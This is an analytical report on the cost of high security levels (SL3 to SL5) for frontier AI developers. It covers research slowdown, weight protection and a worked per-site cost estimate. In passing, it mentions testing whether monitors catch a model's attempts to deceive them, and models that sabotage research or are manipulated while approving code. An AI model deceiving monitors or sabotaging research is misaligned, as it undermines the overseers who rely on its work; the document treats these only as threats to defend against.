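AI companies reportedly have not quite finished SL3, so even perfect records of what they have spent and given up would not include the full cost of higher security levels. Anthropic says that countering advanced state-backed attackers will take more investment. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that "the labs could do a lot more" (Free Press Journal, 2026), and she thinks the government should require it.

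Going from SL3 to SL5 would cost more than a straight-line estimate suggests. SL3 would cost about $463 million over three years, based on prices borrowed from defence contractors. If each further level cost the same, reaching SL5 would add $926 million. At the prices assumed earlier, shielding a single gigawatt data hall and its connections would cost more than that, even before paying for guards, vetting or new chips.

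The time lost so far is even harder to extrapolate to SL5. ailabwatch expects SL5 to be very costly, mainly because it would slow development, and thinks reaching it in less than about two years would be prohibitively expensive. It describes these views as impressions from conversations with security specialists. Anthropic's six-week delay was limited to the period before a training run, whereas an isolated network and restricted access would slow people down for as long as they worked that way. If SL5 slowed research by 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the company would lose six weeks of progress in every 60.

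## Expert judgements on how much research would slow

No company has run frontier research at SL5, so there is no measurement to replace the illustrative 10 percent. People who know the work disagree about how much research would probably slow, and very few of them give a number. Their arguments are easier to judge with a description of one researcher's day under the draft SL5 standard.

### A day on the isolated network

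Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a protected model keeps making a certain kind of mistake. Normally she could start at home on a laptop. Under the rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose, every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so she has to travel to an approved office, leave her phone outside and pass through the interlocking doors. The rules also ban cameras, microphones and video calls there, so she can't show her screen to a colleague in another city. If a run fails at nine in the evening, she can't restart it from home, and the machines may sit idle until someone in the office notices.

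Her analysis needs a small open-source software package that would take a minute to install on an ordinary computer. Here it must first pass the screening for outside material, and the company must also test and sign it if she wants to use it inside a Weight Enclave. Most packages depend on others that need the same treatment, so the first import could take days. The next person who needs the package can presumably use the approved copy, and the delays should shrink as the internal library grows. The company could write its own replacement, but few people would have used it and found its flaws, so an attacker may find it easier to break than a popular public package.

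Next she runs an experiment. If a less sensitive model will do, she loses little time, because the draft lets researchers try out code outside the enclaves before it has passed full human review. An experiment on the protected weights is much slower, because the draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. She can't change a line and immediately rerun the program, since every new version must be tested and signed first.

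Requiring approval for each run would slow short runs proportionally more than long ones. If a run takes *r* hours and approval takes *a* hours, each attempt takes 1 + *a*/*r* times as long as before. If approval took two hours, a half-hour debugging run would take five times as long, while a three-day run would take less than 3 percent longer. The rule would therefore slow research most early in a project, when researchers make many quick attempts.

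Finally, she wants to look inside the model. Suppose one layer produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes each for every token. A million tokens yield 20 gigabytes from that layer alone. Moving those numbers out of the enclave would take about 145 days at about 1,600 bytes per second, RAND's example limit for a one-terabyte model at SL4. A 100-kilobyte chart summarising them would take about a minute. She can export only charts if she knows which ones she needs. The limit is a much bigger problem for exploratory work, where a researcher browses the raw data until something looks odd.

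The effect on her total output depends on how much of her work these steps make up. If they take a share *f* of her time, and security makes them *k* times as long, her output falls to

$$\frac{1}{1 - f + fk}$$

of its previous level. If the steps take 20 percent of her time and become twice as long, she loses 17 percent of her output. If they take 25 percent and become five times as long, she loses half. The formula assumes that she does nothing useful while she waits, so it overstates the loss for anyone who can switch to a second project. Frontier developers have not published figures for *f* or *k*, and most of the disagreement among experts amounts to different guesses about these two numbers.

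### The case for expecting a severe slowdown

Some AI safety researchers think their field badly underestimates the loss. They argue that, besides waiting for approvals, researchers under strict security can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. Interruptions and false alarms also make the work less enjoyable, which could wear down the culture that made the company fast. The formula omits these effects on collaboration and morale, and some of them would last after the software tools had improved.

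Safety research might slow more than research that makes models more capable. Much of it involves probing the newest model in many ways, for example to test whether a monitoring system catches the model's attempts to deceive it. This requires wide access to the models that a security team most wants to restrict. The researchers who make this argument still favour strict security, because they consider theft or sabotage of a dangerous model worse than the delay. Their pessimism about the delay is more credible because they are not using it to argue against security.

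People inside AI companies have expressed similar concerns. *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, treats ASL-4, Anthropic's planned next standard after ASL-3, as roughly the strictest the company could implement without heavily interfering with its work. A comment on the essay argues that resistance to the most capable states becomes crucial once AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold. Even supporters of SL5 at that stage expect it to be a heavy burden, especially if adopted in a hurry. They also expect companies to depend less on selling their models by then, which would reduce the commercial loss.

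A reply in the online thread *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* likewise accepts that security "can be costly in research efficiency". It defends Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, but argues that the standard is too weak for models that could speed up AI research.

Google DeepMind's safety framework describes a similar trade-off. In passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, the company recommends "Security level 4" for models that could automate AI research, even though this may have "substantial innovation costs". It says the whole field must adopt this level. For models that could manipulate people, it counts harm to innovation as a reason against stronger security. The framework doesn't estimate this harm, but DeepMind would have little reason to insist that its rivals adopt the same security if it thought the harm was trivial.

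A former practitioner of formal security doubts that companies would ever accept the isolation and supply chain rules. In this person's experience, organisations that are told what strong protection requires often refuse, adopt something much weaker and then treat it as equivalent. This is one person's experience in other fields, but it suggests that the slowdown may be hard to measure. A company that reports that SL5 hardly slowed its researchers may have found clever ways to work, or it may have granted so many exceptions that it no longer has SL5.

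Brianna Rosen has examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's security. Gupta reports that she too said stronger protection could slow the development of models, because it would require isolated systems, tighter supply chains and less access for employees. According to ynet, she expects financial costs as well. The published accounts don't include how large she thinks the slowdown or the costs would be.

### Protecting the weights and little else

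Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, accepts much of this argument but rejects its conclusion. In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he uses "security doomers" for people who think that companies can't protect AI from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees that the main drawback of security is slower research rather than spending on equipment. He gives the hypothetical example of a measure that slows research by 50 percent, which he says no company could tolerate while its rivals were only months behind. He thinks most individual measures would slow research far less, though adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive.

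He proposes that companies protect less. Like RAND, he relies on the weights being large and few people needing direct access to them. A company can put hardware speed limits on the cables that leave a data centre and let everyone else use the model through a narrow interface. He suspects that protecting a large fraction of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can carry them in their heads.

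Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, rates the protection of weights and secrets separately, and its estimates support the view that secrets are much harder to protect. Dean counts a theft of secrets as successful if the thief gets one of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month, while stealing the weights might require moving two terabytes a month. He calls this a difference of about a million times, but his figures differ by a factor of two billion. He also assumes that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

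Brundage's plan would spare the researcher in the example most of her inconvenience. She could work from home on methods, and freely import packages onto any machine that never handles the weights. The enclave would still slow her down when she looked inside the model, and colleagues who train models would have to adapt their tools too. The slowdown could be close to zero for people who only query the model.

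The plan's weakness is that it protects only the weights, so a rival that steals the training methods and has enough chips could train a comparable model of its own. Brundage replies that secrets are only useful to someone with computing hardware, which governments can control relatively well, and he counts on US export controls to keep Chinese developers short of it. Whether protecting the weights alone is enough therefore depends partly on export controls, which AI companies don't set.

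He also argues that companies and governments can share the cost. He proposes public support for confidential computing and for well-documented, open-source interfaces that let employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. As he understood it then, confidential computing could not yet handle production-size models. In the 2026 tests on Blackwell chips, it handled very large models, some with small losses, so that part of his optimism has held up fairly well. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how the interfaces affect researchers.

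Companies may also have steps they could still take that would barely slow research. Anne Neuberger's remark that they could do much more doesn't mean that they could reach SL5 without slowing down. In 2024 RAND listed measures that it considered feasible within a year but that few companies had adopted, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. These would barely affect researchers who never handle the weights. Anthropic has since adopted some measures of this kind. Research would probably slow sharply only when a company moves on to isolated networks and restricted offices.

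### Designing the rules around researchers

The SL5 Task Force wants to protect research secrets as well as weights while keeping companies productive. Lisa Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-lead, said in *Security*, a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, that the extreme compartmentalisation common in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She considered US security clearances too slow for the industry, which also employs many foreign citizens in critical roles. She thought it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert.

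Thiergart's alternative is to make AI systems radically simpler, because every component gives an attacker another way in. With less software, researchers would also have fewer packages to import and the company would have less code to review. But somebody has to build the simpler system while rivals keep using the convenient one. Thiergart wanted it within one to two years and listed how to do it among the open problems. She also left open whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

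The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published the following year makes several concessions to speed, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, private vetting and looser rules for code outside the enclaves. Other parts, particularly the rules on who may enter a Red Zone without an escort, are as strict as the government programmes Thiergart criticised. A company that adopts the highest of RAND's insight levels, with their strict compartmentalisation, may also suffer the loss of speed that she calls prohibitive.

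During the years of preparation that the Task Force recommends before the six-month activation, companies could stock the internal software library, build analysis tools for the enclaves and let staff practise before the rules become compulsory. A company that skipped this preparation would probably receive a large number of requests for exceptions in the first week. Even with a top-priority government effort, Dean expects a leading developer to take about 12 months to move from the weight-protection equivalent of SL3 to that of SL5, which suggests how long an unprepared company might need.

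Early design could plausibly prevent much of the loss, but there is little evidence yet. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, but MATS gives no results. Thiergart founded a company to make SL5 achievable, so she has a stake in showing that researchers can work under it.

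### If AI agents do much of the work

These arguments become less certain if AI agents take over part of the research. Requirements to work on site and leave phones outside wouldn't slow agents on the isolated network. Agents could also screen imported packages, rewrite outside software, test code before signing and build the analysis tools that researchers need inside the enclave. If they cut the approval time in the earlier example from two hours to six minutes, a half-hour run would take 1.2 times as long as normal instead of five times. All of this is conjecture, because no developer has published measurements of agents doing this work under SL5 rules.

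The draft standard plans for automated research, with experiments running outside the enclaves. To save bandwidth, a protected model could send out only a high-level plan and leave less capable models to carry it out. Those models might carry it out badly, which would also slow research.

Dean expects automation to make secrecy easier, because a company that needs fewer human researchers can give fewer people access. He forecasts that the number of employees with privileged access to recent secrets will fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to around 100 by the end of 2027. The forecast assumes extremely fast AI progress, and Dean doesn't estimate how much the restrictions would slow research in the meantime.

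Automation could also make each remaining delay hold up more work. If agents did a team's weekly work in a day, waiting one day for a human to sign off on code would delay as much work as the team now does in a week. Letting agents approve the code would remove the wait, but attackers might manipulate the agents, and Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against models that sabotage research on their own. A company would have to decide how much it trusts the agents before it could count on the time they save.

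### A trial that could measure the loss

The estimates differ largely because people are judging different projects. Brundage considers protecting only the weights, while the Task Force also wants to protect research. Some of the most pessimistic predictions concern a company that rushes, and Dean's forecast assumes that AI does most of the research. A useful trial would vary these conditions separately instead of comparing ordinary work with a single version of SL5.

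A developer could measure the slowdown in a mock facility, using non-secret models. It would collect several hundred typical research tasks and randomly assign each to ordinary conditions, protection of the weights alone, or the full security rules. In each group, people would do some tasks and AI agents would do the others. The developer would record the time and computing power each task took, have reviewers grade the results without knowing which conditions applied, and log every exception to the rules. It would also have to report the first weeks separately, because people are slow with any unfamiliar system.

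The number of tasks depends on how small a loss the developer wants to detect. With the usual statistical standards, comparing two conditions takes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{(\ln q)^2}$$

tasks in each group, where *q* is how many times as long a task takes under the stricter rules and *σ* measures how much task times vary, on a logarithmic scale. If *σ* is 0.5, which is an assumption, about eight tasks per group would be enough to detect a 50 percent loss of output. Detecting a 10 percent loss would take about 360. A pilot lasting a few weeks could therefore test the most pessimistic predictions, but it could not tell a 5 percent loss from a 15 percent one.

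The trial would miss some slower effects. Researchers may put up with a mock facility for a month and still resign after a year in a real one. A short test also can't show which ideas never arose because two people were not allowed to talk. To measure those losses, a company would have to move a real team onto the isolated network for a year or more and compare its resignations, hiring and results with those of similar teams outside.

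## A worked estimate for one developer

Another search found no itemised public estimate for SL4 or SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes in its passage on stolen weights that closing the industry's security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and facilities, but it gives no amount. Mitch and colleagues rate different kinds of regulation as high, medium or low on how well they limit the burden on industry. Gekker and colleagues had experts rank security measures by cost-effectiveness, and a library of trusted security tools and guidance came first. That ranking can guide a developer's budget, but the amounts can't be worked out from it.

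RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which describes an SL5 facility for running trained models, is the closest thing to a building plan. RAND's public summary gives no price.

This example therefore estimates the cost of SL5 for an imagined developer. The developer has 2,000 researchers and engineers and one site with a gigawatt of computing equipment, where it trains models and runs them for its own research. It sells access to other, less sensitive models that run on rented machines elsewhere, so it loses no sales by isolating the site's network. It has already met SL3 for commercial reasons, so the estimate excludes that spending.

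### The formula

The added security cost per year is

$$A = \sum_i \frac{K_i}{N_i} + R + \ell B + D$$

*K<sub>i</sub>* is the extra purchase price of item *i*, such as shielding for the data hall, and *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of years over which the company spreads that price. *R* is the extra yearly running cost. *ℓ* is the share of computing output that protection uses, *B* is the yearly cost of the protected computing, and *D* is the yearly cost of delay.

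*N<sub>i</sub>* is shorter than the time an item physically lasts, because the company could have earned a return on the money it spent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and other inputs to AI, accounts for that return with a capital recovery factor, which turns a purchase price into a yearly charge. Its factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, equivalent to dividing the price by 4.2 years, and 0.13 for the building, equivalent to dividing by 7.7 years.

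Delay needs a formula of its own:

$$D = w \times \frac{B + W}{52}$$

Here *w* is the number of weeks of research progress the company loses per year, and *W* is what it pays its research staff. The formula values a lost week at what the company spent on it. With 2,000 people at $1 million each, *W* is $2 billion.

The total excludes *S*, the research and development that several developers could share. This includes the design of secure chips and any hardware module for storing weights. A single developer might pay for all of it or almost none.

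### The site without the extra security

Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a typical 1-gigawatt AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the site. This covers servers, networking, the building, electricity, staff, land and taxes. The estimate is for a hypothetical site that a large US technology company owns and fills with NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB200 systems.

Pricing a security premium also requires knowing how much of the $8.5 billion comes from servers and how much from the building. Epoch's variations allow a rough reconstruction. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven, because the company spreads the same purchase price over more years. At discount rates of 6 to 10 percent, the longer life lowers the yearly charge by about 20 cents per dollar of equipment, so for the difference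 to be $6 billion, the equipment must cost about $30 billion. Because Epoch's totals are rounded, the range is roughly $25 billion to $36 billion.

The example assumes that an ordinary building costs $11 million per megawatt. It uses $26 billion because a higher figure would leave too little to pay for such a building.

| Part of the baseline | Purchase price | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | $6.24 billion |
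| Building | $11 billion | $1.43 billion |
| Electricity | | $0.59 billion |
| Everything else | | $0.24 billion |
| Total | | $8.5 billion |

The electricity figure is based on Epoch's assumptions that the equipment draws 71 percent of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other losses add 14 percent, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. The servers cost more than four times as much per year as the building, and this ratio largely determines the rest of the estimate.

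### Low, middle and high inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding the data hall and its connections | $500 million | $1 billion | $3 billion | Assumed |
| Shielded offices | $7.5 million, for 50 people | $300 million, for 2,000 | $600 million, for 2,000 | Assumed |
| Shielding for each of 10,000 racks | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Assumed |
| Extra price of secure servers | None | 2% | 10% | Assumed |
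| Isolated network and new research tools | $100 million | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Assumed |
| Extra guards, at $150,000 a year | 100 | 200 | 500 | Assumed |
| Extra security staff, at $500,000 a year | 50 | 200 | 500 | Assumed |
| Vetting, inspection and outside testing, per year | $10 million | $70 million | $200 million | Assumed, with government vetting fees as a floor |
| Upkeep of the network and tools, per year | One fifth of their price | One fifth | One fifth | Borrowed from defence contractors |
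| Computing output lost | 3% | 10% | 25% | Measured on single servers; the high value is a guess |
| Research progress lost per year | 1 week | 5 weeks | 15 weeks | Assumed, within the range of expert opinion |

Only two rows use outside numbers directly, and neither number comes from a site like this one. Based on the benchmarks, a site that both trains and runs models might lose about 10 percent of its output. The high value allows for unmeasured losses from training across many servers.

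The allowance for the network and tools may be the least certain of the purchase estimates. Codebases at leading AI companies can reach billions of lines, according to a proposal by Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 benchmarks, for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. At an assumed $1 per line, reviewing 500 million lines would use up the middle allowance of $500 million. The LessWrong essay *Implications of the AI security gap* guesses that a list of all the software researchers use at a frontier company would be longer than the essay. The middle allowance assumes the developer removes most of this software instead of reviewing it.

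With these inputs, the formula gives the following illustrative costs.

| Yearly added cost, in millions of dollars | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | 65 | 130 | 390 |
| Offices | 1 | 39 | 78 |
| Racks | 24 | 120 | 480 |
| Secure servers | 0 | 125 | 624 |
| Network and tools | 24 | 120 | 360 |
| Guards and security staff | 40 | 130 | 325 |
| Vetting, inspection and testing | 10 | 70 | 200 |
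| Upkeep | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| Lost computing | 255 | 850 | 2,125 |
| Delay | 202 | 1,010 | 3,029 |
| **Total** | **641** | **2,694** | **7,911** |

The middle total is about $2.7 billion a year, which adds 32 percent to the site's ordinary bill. The low total adds 8 percent and the high total 93 percent. Before the site opens, the developer also needs money for purchases, about $700 million in the low case, $2.8 billion in the middle case and $9.7 billion in the high case.

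The outer columns are less likely than they may look, because each one needs every input to fall at the same end of its range. The middle and high totals also count some losses twice, because a week of delay wastes less computing if protection has already reduced what the machines produce. Correcting for this would take about $80 million off the middle total and $610 million off the high one.

Shared research and development, *S*, is an additional cost, which the example assumes to be $500 million, $2 billion or $5 billion. A developer that paid $2 billion alone, and spread the cost over time as it does the price of servers, would add $480 million a year to its costs. If five developers split the $2 billion equally, each would add $96 million a year.

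A developer that stopped at SL4 would still bear most of the $850 million cost of lost computing, because SL4 already includes confidential computing. It would spend less on the purchases and, if its researchers kept ordinary offices and tools, lose less to delay.

### What moves the total

Changing one input at a time, with everything else at its middle value, gives these totals:

| Input changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value | Difference |
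|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | $1.89 billion | $4.71 billion | $2.83 billion |
| Lost computing | $2.10 billion | $3.97 billion | $1.87 billion |
| All running costs | $2.46 billion | $3.22 billion | $755 million |
| Price of secure servers | $2.57 billion | $3.19 billion | $624 million |
| Shielded racks | $2.60 billion | $3.05 billion | $456 million |
| Network and tools | $2.60 billion | $2.93 billion | $336 million |
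| Data hall | $2.63 billion | $2.95 billion | $325 million |
| Offices | $2.66 billion | $2.73 billion | $77 million |

Delay and lost computing make up 69 percent of the middle total and have the widest ranges. But the order of this table depends partly on how wide the assumed ranges are, so someone confident that research would slow by two to four weeks a year would get a different order.

Comparing equal amounts of money avoids that problem. Shielding the data hall for $1 billion adds 9 percent to the price of the building and costs $130 million a year. Losing either 1.5 percent of the site's computing or four and a half days of research costs about the same. The shielding would have to cost about $6.5 billion, or 59 percent of the building's price, before its annual cost matched the middle estimate for lost computing.

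A developer should therefore be willing to pay a lot for a building that lets people and machines work at nearly full speed. If an extra $500 million of construction saved researchers one week a year by letting them work in the same building as the machines, it would cost $65 million a year and recover $202 million a year.

The annual cost also depends on whether the developer shields the hall or the racks. The developer can keep a shielded hall through several generations of servers, but may have to replace shielded racks whenever the equipment changes size. Using Epoch's factors, a dollar spent on racks costs nearly twice as much per year as a dollar spent on walls. The rating for rack shielding is still unsettled, and could therefore change this developer's bill by a few hundred million dollars a year.

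Some of the uncertainty comes from how long the servers last rather than from security. If they last three years instead of about five, the site's ordinary bill rises to $13 billion, and each percentage point of lost output and each week of delay costs more. The middle total would then rise to about $3.6 billion, even if the other rows stayed the same. If the servers last seven years, it would be about $2.4 billion.

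The value of a lost week is also debatable. The example uses $202 million and assumes that all the site's research falls behind. The earlier estimates for Anthropic's postponed training run were lower, at $91 million a week if the loss was idle computing and $170 million if it was missed sales, but they cover only that run. A developer in a close race might value a week at much more than it spends on payroll and computing in that time. Brundage's hypothetical 50 percent slowdown would raise the middle total to $6.9 billion.

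The table omits the risk of construction delays. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) uses a financial model of data centres to estimate that opening a 100-megawatt US site a year late costs more than $500 million over the site's life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. In proportion, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. That is less than the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion, presumably because a company that opens late also delays some of its spending and still collects much of the revenue later.

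If the shielding, inspections and accreditation delayed the opening by three months, the developer would lose at least $1.25 billion, which is more than the middle estimate of the shielding's cost. A builder who charges a few hundred million dollars extra to finish on time could therefore cost less overall.

### Building it in or adding it later

The $1 billion for the data hall is the cost if the developer plans the shielding from the start. But many developers will already have ordinary data centres when they decide they need SL5.

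Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI looked at such sites for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including executives of companies that design and build data centres. Edouard Harris told TIME that the country could end up with dozens of sites that are "essentially stranded assets" because nobody can retrofit them to the necessary level of security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, reaches the more moderate conclusion that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and sometimes necessary.

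Neither claim includes a cost figure, but the example allows a rough estimate. Suppose that adding the shielding afterwards costs twice as much, $2 billion, and that each part of the hall has to shut down for three months. The idle machines cost another $2 billion, after subtracting the electricity they don't use. Working on one section at a time would keep most of the site running, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of idle machines, because each one would still be shut down for three months.

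| | Shielding in the original plan | Retrofit of a working site |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Idle machines | None | $2 billion |
| Total | $1 billion | $4 billion |

On these numbers, building the shielding in from the start is cheaper on average if the developer puts the chance of needing SL5 at that site above one in four. The threshold is higher if the retrofit can wait until the servers are replaced, because the hall will be partly empty then anyway. With no idle machines, the retrofit costs $2 billion and the threshold is one in two.

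Security checks on parts are much harder to add later than walls. IAPS warns that an attacker can plant a back door in cables, cooling equipment or power systems before anyone installs them. A developer that bought these parts without SL5 checks would have to inspect or replace them, because a new shield around the hall would do nothing about a compromised part inside it. Replacement could be slow. TIME reports that many critical data-centre components are made mostly or exclusively in China, and that many of them have waiting lists of several years.

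Replacing the servers could cost even more. If those in an existing hall lack the security features that SL5 requires, the developer has to buy new ones, and the servers in the example cost $26 billion. The developer would recover part of this by using the old servers elsewhere, and it would have replaced them within several years anyway. The extra cost is therefore far larger for a developer that has just filled a hall than for one whose servers are nearly worn out.

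"Stranded" probably overstates the financial loss. A site that can't reach SL5 can still serve customers with less sensitive models, which make up most of what AI companies sell. The developer would need another building for its most sensitive work, but it wouldn't have to write off the first one. The word fits better from a government's point of view. If officials decided in a hurry that a model needed SL5 protection, they couldn't use ordinary sites, however many there were.

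Gladstone AI advises the US government on the security implications of AI, so it benefits somewhat if the subject seems urgent. The public version of its study is also redacted, so outsiders can't check all the technical reasons a retrofit might fail. But the general point about cost is hardly controversial.

### Protecting one small facility

A developer could avoid most of these expenses by protecting only a small part of its computing. RAND's design is for a purpose-built facility that only runs trained models. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers prove mathematically that the rules for moving data between the parts work as intended.

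RAND says companies and governments can build such facilities now with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Much of the difference is probably due to the facility's narrower job. It doesn't train models, its software stays fixed, few people may enter, and it has little connection to the outside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but detailed design and prototyping have yet to start, so no such facility has shown in practice that the design works.

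This kind of design comes from removing functions before adding defences. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young, describes how they listed the steps a data centre has to perform and cut every one they could. The resulting site can tolerate delays and interruptions, has fixed software and no networking, and keeps very few people on the premises. Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside".

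That conclusion is a concern for the gigawatt site's budget, because the imagined developer does roughly what Comer and Young advise against. It puts controls around a busy research site where people constantly write new code. It might spend $2.7 billion a year and still not keep out the most capable states.

A small 10-megawatt facility with 100 racks would cost much less to secure. The next table uses the middle unit prices where they apply and new assumptions elsewhere.

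| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded hall and offices | $17.5 million, with offices for 50 people | $2.3 million |
| Racks and secure servers | $10.2 million extra | $2.4 million |
| Custom devices and fixed software | $100 million | $24 million |
| Guards and security staff | 50 guards, 40 security staff | $27.5 million |
| Vetting, inspection and testing | | $10 million |
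| Upkeep | One fifth of the price of devices and software | $20 million |
| Lost computing | 3% of an $85 million bill | $2.6 million |
| **Total** | | **About $89 million** |

This is about 3 percent of the middle total for the gigawatt site. If the developer wouldn't otherwise have bought these machines, their ordinary cost of about $85 million a year brings the total to about $174 million. The small facility costs more per megawatt, $8.9 million compared with $2.7 million, because it needs special devices and round-the-clock guards however few racks it holds.

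The table has no row for delay because nearly all research continues elsewhere under the old rules. This is also the plan's main weakness. The model has to come from a training site, and a state that copies the weights there doesn't need to break into the small facility. Research secrets also stay in ordinary offices. If the developer keeps serving the same model to customers from other data centres, protecting the copy in the small facility does nothing to keep the weights secret.

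The small facility makes more sense as a place to move a model that turns out to be critical only after training. Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress includes this among the uses for small pilots, supported by the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy, that would run models but not pretrain them. The developer would have to delete every other copy of the model and give up any sales from it, and the move would fail if someone had already stolen a copy. Spending $89 million a year to have that option is easy to justify if a developer expects to train such a model, but it buys a different kind of protection from the one priced in the gigawatt estimate.

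The developer could take a middle course, protecting the weights across the whole site but leaving research secrets under ordinary corporate rules. If only 50 custodians needed shielded offices and research slowed by one week a year instead of five, the total would fall from $2.7 billion to about $1.85 billion. Nearly all the saving would come from the shorter delay, and only $38 million from shielding less office space.

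### Checking the total against "tens of billions"

Nevo's proposal also contains what seems to be the only public top-down figure. After the pilots, he wants the government to lead construction of full-scale SL5 facilities, which it would own and run with private partners, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. He writes that this would require "tens of billions in funding".

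He doesn't say whether the money would pay for whole data centres, including their chips, or only for the extra security. The example can show which reading is more plausible.

| | Middle value for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion |
| Ordinary building | $11 billion |
| Security purchases | $2.8 billion |
| Whole site | $39.8 billion |

It seems more natural to read Nevo's "tens of billions" as the full cost of building the facilities, because he is discussing construction by a government that would own them. One complete site falls within that range. The phrase could mean security alone, since he writes of facilities in the plural. In that case, $20 billion would secure about seven gigawatt sites at the middle price, or two at the high price.

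If that is right, his figure is consistent with the example but is only weak evidence for it, because the whole site would still cost tens of billions if the security purchases were ten times smaller or three times larger. It would also be wrong to quote his phrase as the price of SL5 for a company that was going to buy the chips anyway.

If he means security alone, and for a single site of this size, the example's cost estimate is far too low. Security purchases of $20 billion would cost $2.6 billion a year if they all went into the building, or $4.8 billion a year if they all went into equipment. The middle total would rise to between $4.8 billion and $7 billion, and construction and equipment would matter more than delay.

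Nevo knows the field well, but he is arguing for a government programme and shows no calculation. As an earlier step, he proposes a feasibility study that would develop detailed construction requirements and examine which existing facilities could be retrofitted. Either piece of work would improve the estimate more than further interpretation of his phrase.

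## Which developers could meet the highest levels, and who would pay

A few companies could afford the $2.7 billion a year in the worked example, but it is far beyond most others. Whether those few would spend it on SL5 depends largely on how much of the damage from a theft would fall on them. Even a developer that pays for SL5 may lack things that only a government can supply.

### What the largest developers could afford

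Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion a year at the same rate, though quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. SL5 would take 4 percent of that annual revenue under the middle estimate and about 12 percent under the high estimate of $7.9 billion. The middle estimate is also less than the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic will pay under its contract with SpaceXAI once all the computing capacity is available. Neither Anthropic's revenue nor the large net loss in its prospectus shows exactly how much the company is free to spend, because revenue doesn't account for expenses and a net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash.

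OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so outsiders know less about its finances. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. These valuations reflect share prices, not cash, but they show how easily the companies could raise more money. If either company sold new shares to pay for the example's $2.8 billion of security purchases, existing owners would give up about 0.3 percent of OpenAI or 0.7 percent of Anthropic. In a single sale in October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff reportedly sold $6.6 billion of their shares, more than twice the cost of those purchases.

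The largest cloud companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are in a stronger position because they can pay for data centres with income from their other businesses. In the worked example, the security purchases add about 8 percent to the $37 billion price of an ordinary gigawatt site. A company that can pay for such a site can presumably pay the extra 8 percent.

Jeffrey, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team, gave a much higher estimate in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that his estimate was not well calibrated. The imagined developer spends $10.5 billion a year on computing and research staff, so security would have to cost $5.25 billion to make up a third of the total. That is about twice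 the middle estimate but below the high one. Anthropic's revenue would cover it, though a company would think much harder about spending that much.

### Why smaller developers pay more for their size

Fixed costs are hardest on small developers, because even a small site needs tools for its isolated network and guards on duty all night. The table compares the gigawatt developer with a hypothetical company that has 50 megawatts of computing, 200 researchers and engineers, and $1 billion in annual revenue. It uses the middle unit prices for both, except that the smaller company has 50 guards and 40 extra security staff and spends $10 million a year on vetting, inspection and testing.

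| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Gigawatt developer | 50-megawatt developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, offices, racks, servers, lost computing and delay | 2,274 | 125 |
| Network, tools, upkeep, guards, security staff, vetting and testing | 420 | 258 |
| **Total added cost** | **2,694** | **383** |
| Ordinary computing and research payroll | 10,500 | 625 |
| Added cost as a share of the ordinary bill | 26% | 61% |

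The smaller company would spend 38 percent of its revenue on added security. If it needed only $100 million of network equipment and tools instead of $500 million, the total would fall to about $207 million, or 21 percent of revenue. Few companies could survive either expense while their competitors paid nothing for added security.

Many mid-sized developers, however, don't need SL5. Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models, so those weights don't need protection from theft. A state is also unlikely to mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that is well behind the best ones. A small company that trains an unusually dangerous model, such as one specialised in biology, is a more difficult case, because the harm from theft doesn't depend on the company's size.

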